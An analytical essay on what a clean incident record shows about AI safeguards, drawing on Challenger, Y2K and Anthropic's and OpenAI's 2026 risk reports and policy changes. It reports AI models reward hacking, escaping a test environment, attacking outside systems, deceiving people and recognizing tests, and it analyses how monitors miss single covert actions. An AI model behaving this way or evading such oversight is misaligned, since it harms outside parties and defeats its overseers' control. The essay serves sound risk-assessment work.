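### Openly downloadable models as a comparison group

A much larger group uses models with almost no enforceable safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to refuse less, so s is close to zero for a determined attacker.

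If open models were as capable as the protected closed models, and attackers used them as much, a lack of catastrophes involving open models would weaken the case that the safeguards worked. It would suggest that few people were trying or that the models weren't much help, and either explanation would apply to the protected models too. By the rule of three, zero recorded incidents with open models is compatible with an expected number of up to about three. The safeguards on the closed models are then unlikely to have prevented more than about three incidents.

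Differences between the groups can raise that limit substantially. Suppose an attempt is ten times as likely to succeed with an unprotected version of the closed model as with the open one, and investigators are twice as likely to trace the resulting harm to the closed model. With the same number of attempts, the limit rises from three to 3 × 10 × 2, or 60. The lack of recorded incidents with open models would then be consistent with the safeguards having prevented 60 recorded incidents or none.

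In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace et al. (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed model below the level OpenAI rates as "High" capability in those areas. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models. If gpt-oss was too weak to help attackers much, we would expect little harm from it even without safeguards, so its lack of recorded harm is weak evidence about the safeguards on a stronger model such as Fable 5.

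Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the best open models at the time performed about 15% worse than closed ones. That figure can't be converted directly into a difference in c. A model that is 15% worse overall might be nearly as useful to an attacker, or it might fail at the one step the attacker can't manage alone.

Other open models have had less testing. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. A reviewer who doesn't know what those models could do can't tell how surprising their lack of recorded harm is.

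Misuse of open models is also harder to detect. No company has logs of what people ask a downloaded model, so failed plots and near misses will mostly go unseen. A mass-casualty attack would be noticed whatever tools the attacker used, so the lack of one is fairly solid evidence. But investigators might never learn that an open model had helped, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that the dangers of these models may become clear only after a major misuse.

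Closed models can be weakly protected too. In February, Anthropic wrote that widely known universal jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most AI models that lacked classifiers like its own. If so, many closed models belong in the comparison group alongside open ones. Their developers have logs, which makes them more informative than open models in one respect, provided that somebody searches those logs.

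The fairest comparison is between models of equal capability, even if their developers released them at different times. Suppose an open model released this year is as good at biology as a closed model was last year. If the open model is widely used for a year and nobody causes a catastrophe with it, then probably nobody would have caused one with the closed model last year, even without its safeguards. Adding the safeguards could still have been the right decision, since the developer couldn't have known this in advance.

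Such a comparison needs time because an attacker who downloads a model today may need months to make a weapon. Mowshowitz also thinks there will probably be no attack until well after models have enabled some of the people who want to carry one out. A year without a catastrophe is therefore better evidence about the open models available at its start than about those released near its end.

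## How quiet periods change what organizations believe and do

After a year without a serious incident, a developer has to decide whether to keep its safeguards. The safeguards take up engineers' time and block some honest users, and in a quiet year they have no visible benefit. Organizations in this position may wrongly conclude that a risk they took was safe because nothing went wrong, or that a harm they prevented was never coming.

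### How margins of safety shrink

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the first mistake. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets let hot gas escape. Vaughan called the process that led to the launch the "normalization of deviance".

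Hot gas first eroded one of the rings on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. The design allowed for no erosion, but the shuttle had come home safely. Engineers studied the damage and decided that the joint could tolerate that much, partly because a second ring sat behind the first. From then on, they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. In January 1985 gas blew past a primary ring, and that April it burned through one and reached the backup. After each safe return, the engineers raised the limit on the damage they would accept.

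NASA reacted to the April damage by placing a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for each one, including Challenger's last. The night before that launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Vaughan found that the people involved were mostly following normal procedures. After so many safe returns, the engineers in effect had to prove the launch was dangerous, which they couldn't do.

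They might have made a stronger case with data they already had. When they looked for a link between cold and damage, they plotted only the flights with damage, and the link was hard to see. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Managers had also claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded only a third of the way through a ring. Feynman objected that a bridge designed to carry a load without cracking has no safety factor if a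 beam cracks a third of the way through. He compared the argument from past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last could hardly have settled the disagreement between engineers and managers. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was over 99.9%. The safe flights were therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

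If an organization relaxes a little after each success, its record can look best when the danger is greatest. Suppose a developer begins with a 0.5% yearly chance of a serious incident, and after every quiet year it makes a change that doubles the chance. It has an 85% chance of getting through the first five years without a serious incident. If it does, it enters the sixth year with its longest clean record so far and a 16% chance of an incident that year.

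Relaxing a limit isn't always a mistake, because some limits are stricter than they need to be. We also hear much more about the tolerated faults that led to disasters than about those that never did. The O-ring decisions were so poor because nobody had predicted the erosion or properly understood it. A test showing that a filter blocks harmless questions gives a developer a better reason to loosen it than the fact that nothing has happened yet.

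### Near misses that look like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge lucky outcomes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, who included students and NASA staff, read about a manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft under time pressure. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. In the third, it was facing the wrong way and was lost. The manager made the same decisions each time, but participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the failure.

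Another of their experiments asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover through a coming storm. Everyone received the same estimate of the chance of damage, but participants who also learned that earlier rovers had come through storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They were more willing because the same probability felt less dangerous to them, not simply because they had calculated a lower one.

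It can be reasonable to lower your estimate of a risk somewhat after safe outcomes. Suppose you think the chance of damage in each storm is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, so your average estimate is 25%. After three rovers get through safely, your estimate should fall to about 17%. But if you already know the chance is 40%, three safe outcomes shouldn't change your estimate.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) explains why near misses are hard to interpret. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real threat and that pilots can avoid them. March, Sproull and Tamuz describe these two readings as "the reality of danger in the guise of safety" and the reverse. They recommend that organizations with few disasters to learn from study each event in more detail, collect several interpretations of it, and work out what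 could have happened instead. They also warn that everyone in an organization may come to share a wrong interpretation.

Later experiments suggest that how a near miss is described affects what people do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. After Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, a developer could point out that no detective wasted time on it, or that a more convincing tip might have misled an investigation before Anthropic noticed.

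### When successful prevention looks unnecessary

Feynman praised the team that checked the shuttle's flight software, but he reported that managers had suggested cutting back its elaborate and expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. He thought NASA should resist this because users kept requesting changes, and even a small change to one part of a program could cause errors in another.

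Prevention can work so well that it looks like a waste of money. People often call this the "prevention paradox", but "preparedness paradox" is more precise. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined "prevention paradox" to describe how a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

The best-known example is the Year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date arrived.

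In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of this spending was wasted. Some countries, and many small businesses and schools, had done little to prepare, yet they also had few problems. They look like a comparison group without the safeguard. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the repairs, replied to such skeptics in *The Millennium Bug Was Real* (2019) that programmers had found and fixed a great many genuine faults.

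Countries that spent little on repairs are a weaker comparison group than they appear, because they also benefited from repairs made by others. Suppose two countries each have 100 serious faults. International software suppliers fix 70 of them in both countries, mainly because customers in country A demand it, and A's own programmers fix 25 more. Country A then has five failures and country B has 30. Comparing the two suggests that the repairs prevented 25 failures, when they actually prevented 95 in A and 70 in B. Countries that spent little also tended to rely less on old, custom-built software.

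Some Y2K faults got through. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Nobody discovered the error until May 2000. Before the deadline, engineers had set the clocks of unrepaired systems forward and watched some of them fail. These failures are much better evidence that the repairs mattered than the quiet New Year is, although they don't show that every repair was worth the money. The critics have a stronger case when they argue that organizations should have repaired the critical systems first and fixed many of the others only if they failed.

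An AI developer that removes a useful safeguard may not discover the mistake for years. The Year 2000 problem had a date after which most of the danger was over, but AI developers have no such date. Suppose a classifier prevents a serious incident that would otherwise have a 2% chance of happening each year. If the developer removes it, there is an 82% chance that the next ten years will pass without such an incident, and the managers who removed it will seem to have been right. If ten developers do the same, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will have a serious incident in that time.

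Anthropic has tried to show the value of a precaution whose effects are normally invisible. Its models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, and they may learn to cheat if a task rewards it. In April 2026 the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It suspected that such checks had prevented worse incidents, so it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. Anthropic found that in simulations this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. None of the publicly available models it tested behaved as badly.

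Like setting the clocks forward, the experiment shows what the precaution guards against without waiting for a real failure. But it probably exaggerates the benefit, because most of Anthropic's normal tasks were sound. A model trained on them without any checks would have had a much smaller share of flawed tasks than in the experiment.

### Anthropic's "very low" rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated its models' contribution to the risk of a catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company relied mainly on its classifiers, which it trusted partly because it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for them since May 2025.

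That absence had some value as evidence because people were looking for jailbreaks. More than 100 outside hackers a month were trying to get past the classifiers, for rewards of up to $45,000. Investigators hired by Anthropic also searched private forums and found no universal jailbreaks, but the company acknowledged that they may not have got into the right forums. It had also cut back on offline monitoring, which checks exchanges after they happen, because the results hadn't been "actionable enough". In 2025 it had described this monitoring as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in use, so after the cutback, not hearing of any jailbreaks was weaker evidence that there were none.

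The classifiers weren't running on the human feedback platforms, so nobody needed a jailbreak there. Anthropic found that gap in April and corrected the rating in its next report, published on August 14. According to The Next Web, the company now assesses the February risk as "low" and admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It is hard to tell how large a correction this is because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions.

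NASA's engineers saw the O-ring damage and got used to it, whereas Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it chose the rating. Anthropic's February error was to trust a safeguard without checking that it ran everywhere it was supposed to.

The hacking tests in which Claude attacked real organizations are a closer parallel. Anthropic blamed the attacks on two flaws, biased reasoning and recklessness. It knew about both before the attacks, much as NASA knew about the erosion, and had described them in the documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic had also been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

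Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company has been tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

Even after the attacks came to light, Anthropic first gave the more comforting interpretation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. According to Calvin, Anthropic blamed the misconfigured test environment in a letter to Congress and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. The office of US Representative Casar noted that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

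The incidents changed Anthropic's view of the risk from misaligned models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and the February report had both rated that risk "very low". In August the company raised the rating to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but said the recent incidents had made it less certain. An organization that was normalizing deviance would have been more likely to leave the rating unchanged. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium".

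### Looser commitments

Anthropic also changed its rules during this period. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and turned some of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

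Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were moving slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to bind the company "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

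Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that rigid promises are hard to get right years in advance, and that a bad one can lead people to follow its wording but neglect its purpose. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak. But he thinks it put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly pause.

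Critics were more concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making future trust and cooperation harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them. Habryka still thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, as long as people hold it accountable for the broken promise.

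In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund take a middle position. They think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would ever pause, and an escape clause had allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. As they also stress, the company kept all of its existing safeguards, so the margin that shrank was one it had promised for the future.

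Anthropic also changed the wording of one threshold. In February, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams, and Anthropic judged that its models fell short. By July, the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The August report said that the company's models might significantly help such teams but did not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only the two conclusions could easily think that nothing had changed.

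Mowshowitz accepts that substituting for experts is a reasonable main concern, but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. More generally, he expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing one. Anthropic's behavior fits both predictions, since it narrowed the threshold but launched Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict biology filters.

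Anthropic did not say it made the changes because nothing bad had happened, and competition explains them better than complacency does. A quiet period may still have contributed. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which Anthropic cannot make a good case that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. A catastrophe would have ended that uncertainty, and Anthropic would then have found it much harder to drop its promise to pause.

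### Narrower biology filters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. On August 7, 2026, it narrowed the filters, which reduced diverted requests by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The original filters diverted legitimate questions from people who wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results, as well as from students and doctors. Anthropic had expected this, but it judged that the model could significantly help someone build a biological weapon and that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Even after the change, the filters divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

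This looks more like correcting an overly strict limit than normalizing deviance. Anthropic had chosen the broad filters as a starting point. Before narrowing them, it consulted experts, rewrote the rules that define harmful content, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked dangerous requests. But the announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests that the old and new versions miss, so although outsiders can see how much more convenient the system became for users, they can't tell how much protection was lost, if any.

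If people keep asking the same questions, the change should also reduce the number of biology requests Anthropic blocks by about 85%. Anyone who later takes that drop as a sign that the threat has declined will be mistaken.

### Caution without a catastrophe

Two decisions later in 2026 show that companies sometimes hold back before a disaster forces them to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model After Internal Safety Tests*). It reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble staying within its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

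At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

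Neither decision followed a truly quiet period, since both companies had spent the summer and fall explaining how their models had attacked real systems. But nobody had died in those attacks, and a company could have treated them as proof that its models' mistakes were manageable. OpenAI instead acted on a test result, which it could get without waiting for harm. Both companies may now face the preparedness paradox. If nothing goes wrong, critics can say GPT-6.1 would have been fine and the six weeks were wasted, and the incident record won't show whether they are right.

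### Remedies and the evidence for them

A developer can make it harder to relax its own standards by writing down in advance what would justify loosening a safeguard. For example, it might agree to narrow a filter only if the new version catches 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests and testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, regardless of how many months have passed without an incident.

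Medical research offers some evidence that such rules help. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, but the difference suggests that people who can choose their criteria after seeing the results often find what they hope for.

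Conditions fixed in advance can still fail. NASA's launch constraint failed because the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it himself. Someone who doesn't want the launch should have to approve any exception. Conditions also cover only the risks that somebody thought of. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before going back. Most teams had met them by early summer, but the effort had overlooked third-party safety tests, where Claude's attacks on real organizations took place.

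Expiry dates force a developer to defend a safety claim again or give it up. Anthropic's policy of publishing a risk report every three to six months has a similar effect, and the August report did correct the February rating. Direct evidence that expiry dates prevent accidents is hard to find, and their value depends on how thorough each review is. If reviews take place every T months, and each has a probability q of finding a particular gap, the gap will last on average

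T × (1/q − 1/2) months

If a review every six months always finds the gap, the gap lasts three months on average. If each review has only a 25% chance of finding it, the average is 21 months, and reviewing twice as often still leaves it at more than ten months. Anthropic's February review missed the classifier gap, so reissuing the same argument with a new date wouldn't have helped.

An organization that has no disasters can still learn by counting near misses, but evidence from airlines suggests that this works only some of the time. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analyzed American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs.

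A count of near misses alone is therefore unlikely to change much. Developers could also record how many safeguards were left when each event stopped, to distinguish an attack halted by the last safeguard from one halted by the first. They shouldn't reward teams for low counts, because the easiest way to lower a count is to stop reporting near misses.

Drills test a safeguard when no real threat does. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked to ABC News. The lack of recent hijackings had not revealed how poor the screening was. An AI developer could run a similar drill by secretly switching off a classifier in a closed copy of its system and timing how long anyone takes to notice.

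Practice can also improve the response to rare emergencies. Draycott and colleagues (2006), in *Does Training in Obstetric Emergencies Improve Neonatal Outcome?*, studied a hospital in Bristol, England, that introduced regular emergency drills for its maternity staff. The rate of brain injury from lack of oxygen fell by about half, from 27.3 to 13.6 per 10,000 births, although a before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't rule out other causes.

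The strongest evidence concerns outside review and shows that the reviewer's incentives matter a great deal. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

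Anthropic's arrangements are closer to the old system in Gujarat because the company appoints its own reviewers, though it says they must be free of major conflicts of interest. Williams and Freund note that its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. A review can also miss a problem outside its scope. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, not the one on biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, can request an outside review of the whole report, but it hadn't done so by August.

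For the August report, Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft against internal documents and messages. The model's 24-minute review included criticisms that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that the company had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic agreed the criticisms were fair and published them, but it left the incident out.

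## Judging a claim that safeguards kept the record clean

A developer that credits its safeguards for a year without serious incidents makes a claim about every factor in R = A × c × (1 − s) × d. Attempts must have been common enough, and the model capable enough, to make incidents likely without the safeguards. The safeguards must have prevented nearly all of those incidents, and someone would have to have noticed any that still occurred.

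Companies rarely make claims that precise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that their statements about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. She thinks auditing safety arguments is premature while there are no settled ways to measure the risk, so outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence. The procedure below doesn't solve that problem, but a developer that can't complete a step will know which evidence it lacks.

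### A procedure for writing or reviewing the claim

1. Fix the kind of harm, its severity, the models covered and the dates.
2. State the exposure, and how much of it took place where the safeguard was running.
3. Estimate attempts (A), capability (c), the safeguard's effect (s) and detection (d) separately, each as a range.
4. Calculate how many recorded incidents to expect with the safeguard and without it.
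5. Name every other explanation under which an empty record would still have been reasonably likely.
6. Write down which findings would change the conclusion.
7. Set a date or event after which the claim expires.

The developer should choose the severity threshold before it looks at the record. Otherwise it can set the threshold just above its worst incident and call the year clean.

Exposure is easy to misjudge because developers often run their own models with safeguards off. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Claude also lacked the monitoring and classifiers that protect its public versions when it attacked real organizations. A claim about the safeguards on public models doesn't cover these uses, or the eleven months in which Anthropic's contractors used models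 without biological classifiers.

The estimates in step 3 have to be based on evidence other than the lack of incidents. A developer that lowers its estimate of A because nothing happened that year, and then cites the low A to explain why nothing happened, is reasoning in a circle.

Anthropic has tried separating its evidence in a similar way. In the pilot report that Bowman and colleagues introduced, Anthropic (2025) stated for each possible route to catastrophe how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, the model's goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behavior, and anything specific to that route. The general evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that a model would have to carry out reliably for a long time without anyone noticing, but less reassuring about harm from a single action.

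### The procedure applied to an invented developer

Suppose that in 2026 a developer recorded no cyberattacks in which its public model contributed to at least $10 million in damage. A classifier ran on all public traffic all year. The developer's estimates are still rough.

| Factor | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the year (A) | 5–40 | Investigations of suspicious accounts |
| Chance of harm without the classifier (c) | 0.01–0.2 | A small uplift trial with the classifier off |
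| Share of harms stopped (s) | 0.80–0.98 | Red-teaming |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.3–0.9 | Planted test cases and a check against known attacks |

Without the classifier, the expected number of recorded incidents a year runs from 5 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.015 at the lowest values to 40 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 7.2 at the highest. With the classifier, it runs from 0.015 × 0.02 = 0.0003 to 7.2 × 0.2 = 1.44.

If we would expect 0.015 recorded incidents in a year without the classifier, the chance of recording none was already 98.5%, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the classifier worked. If we would expect 7.2, that chance was 0.07%, and something must have been stopping the attacks. We can't tell from the record which number is closer to the truth. In the middle of the ranges, with about 14 attempts and a 4.5% chance of harm from each, we would expect 0.33 recorded incidents without the classifier.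 The chance of a year with no recorded incidents would then be 72% without the classifier and 98% with it.

The record doesn't narrow the developer's ranges much either. If the classifier works, even the worst combination of values in those ranges gives a 24% chance of an empty year, so the developer would need just over two such years to rule out that one combination with 95% confidence.

For step 5, the developer can assume that the classifier stopped nothing and check whether a year with no recorded incidents would still have had more than a 5% chance, which means fewer than about three expected incidents. If the model is weak (c = 0.01), we would expect at most 0.36 recorded incidents, so the chance of an empty year was at least 70%. The chance was at least 41% if there are few attackers (A = 5) and at least 9% if detection is poor (d = 0.3). All three chances are above 5%, so any of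 these explanations, alone or together, could account for the empty year.

Poor detection can leave incidents unrecorded even if the classifier works. With the highest A and c and the lowest s, the developer should expect 1.6 serious incidents a year. If it notices only 30% of them, it should expect about 1.1 to go unrecorded, even in a year when it records none.

The developer now has to decide what to study next. The number of recorded incidents expected without the classifier is currently anywhere from 0.015 to 7.2. The table shows how that range would change if new evidence settled one or two of the factors.

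| Factor settled | Expected incidents if it is at its lowest | Expected incidents if it is at its highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.015–0.36 | 0.3–7.2 | 24 |
| A | 0.015–0.9 | 0.12–7.2 | 60 |
| d | 0.015–2.4 | 0.045–7.2 | 160 |
| s | 0.015–7.2 | 0.015–7.2 | 480 |
| A and c | 0.015–0.045 | 2.4–7.2 | 3 |

A better uplift trial would help most, followed by a better count of attempts. More red-teaming wouldn't help with this question, because s doesn't affect what would have happened without the classifier, but it would help the developer estimate the remaining risk. The share of harms that gets through could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, so determining s would narrow the risk estimate slightly more than determining A.

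Low detection alone can still prevent a clean record from showing that the classifier worked. If d is 0.3, even 40 attempts with a 20% chance of harm would lead to only 2.4 recorded incidents on average without the classifier. A year with no recorded incidents would then be compatible with a useless classifier, whatever the developer learned about A and c within these ranges.

Suppose further work puts A between 30 and 40, c between 0.15 and 0.2, and d at 0.8 or higher. We would then expect at least 30 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 3.6 recorded incidents in a year without the classifier, and the chance of recording none would be below 3%. The developer could reasonably claim that its classifier had probably prevented serious cyberattacks. It should add that the claim would fail if, for example, half of the supposed attackers turned out to be security researchers, because the expected number would fall to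 1.8 and the chance of recording none would rise to 17%. The developer could set the claim to expire after six months, or earlier if it changes the model or the classifier.

### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The argument mainly covers Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, as both stood on July 15. The report covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors in code to help future models, escaping to outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments.

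This part of the report leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz thinks this scope is too narrow, because much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach was harm that agents caused incidentally while pursuing other goals.

Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it might have missed. It then divides the unknown kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. The expected harm from each is

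chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not mitigated

The last term serves the same purpose as 1 − s. Detection has no separate term, although most of the other estimates depend on it. The report has eight main claims.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Experience |
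| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments and tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The same kinds of evidence, but weaker, and limited capability |
| 5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards, especially monitoring |
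| 6. It would be somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards, with less confidence |
| 7. The threat modeling is sufficient | Judgment |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgment about difficulty and motive |

A model has strong covert capabilities if it can deliberately get around the company's oversight. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. If that is right, a severely misaligned model would probably have been noticed, so the lack of observed cases is some evidence against severe misalignment. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could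 undermine the tests behind Claim 1 as well.

Claims 2, 3 and 4 depend partly on experience. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but not catastrophically, and it has seen no sign of severe misalignment in earlier models that it trained in similar ways. The February report included experience with earlier models in its first claim. In August, Anthropic put covert capabilities first. This order makes the argument easier to follow, because covert capabilities determine how strong the experience is as evidence.

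The experience was also incomplete, because when Anthropic published the report in August, it hadn't reviewed the transcripts of UK AISI's July test of Mythos 5. It published its assessment of them on October 23.

The training experiments also support Claim 3. Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned across many situations and found their behavior easy to spot. It infers that accidental misalignment on that scale would be easy to spot too, though the Hugging Face breach made it less confident of this. The experiments are useful because the researchers knew the misalignment was there. But a model that became misaligned by accident might behave more subtly than one made misaligned on purpose.

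For most threats inside the company, the safeguards argument in Claim 5 relies on a chain of events. A model would probably have to try several times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, a monitor would catch at least one, and staff would then respond. If a share m of attempts happens under monitoring, and a monitor catches a share k of those, the chance of catching at least one of n independent attempts is

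1 − (1 − m × k)^n

With m = 0.8 and k = 0.3, Anthropic would catch at least one of ten attempts 94% of the time. It would catch a single attempt only 24% of the time, so the argument is much weaker for harm that takes only one action.

The catch rate can also be far lower for some kinds of behavior. With k = 0.01, about the rate at which one of Anthropic's monitors flagged Mythos 5's actions in the malicious package incident, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts falls to 8%. Repeated attempts do little to raise the chance of detection if the same misleading reasoning gets past the monitor every time.

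Mowshowitz also doubts the chain, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates a good deal of minor misbehavior, so an early attempt at something worse might not stand out. Like Representative Casar's office, he points out that Anthropic found the attacks in its own hacking tests only after OpenAI's breach had prompted a search. Anthropic's later, much wider search doesn't fully address his doubts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found only the four known incidents, all from tests built by the same outside partner. The search is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

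Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about has, by definition, escaped its detection. He also thinks a list of eight routes can't show that other routes are safe, because Anthropic chose and prepared for those eight, and a surprise would probably come from something it hadn't considered.

### METR's verdict and its reasons

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

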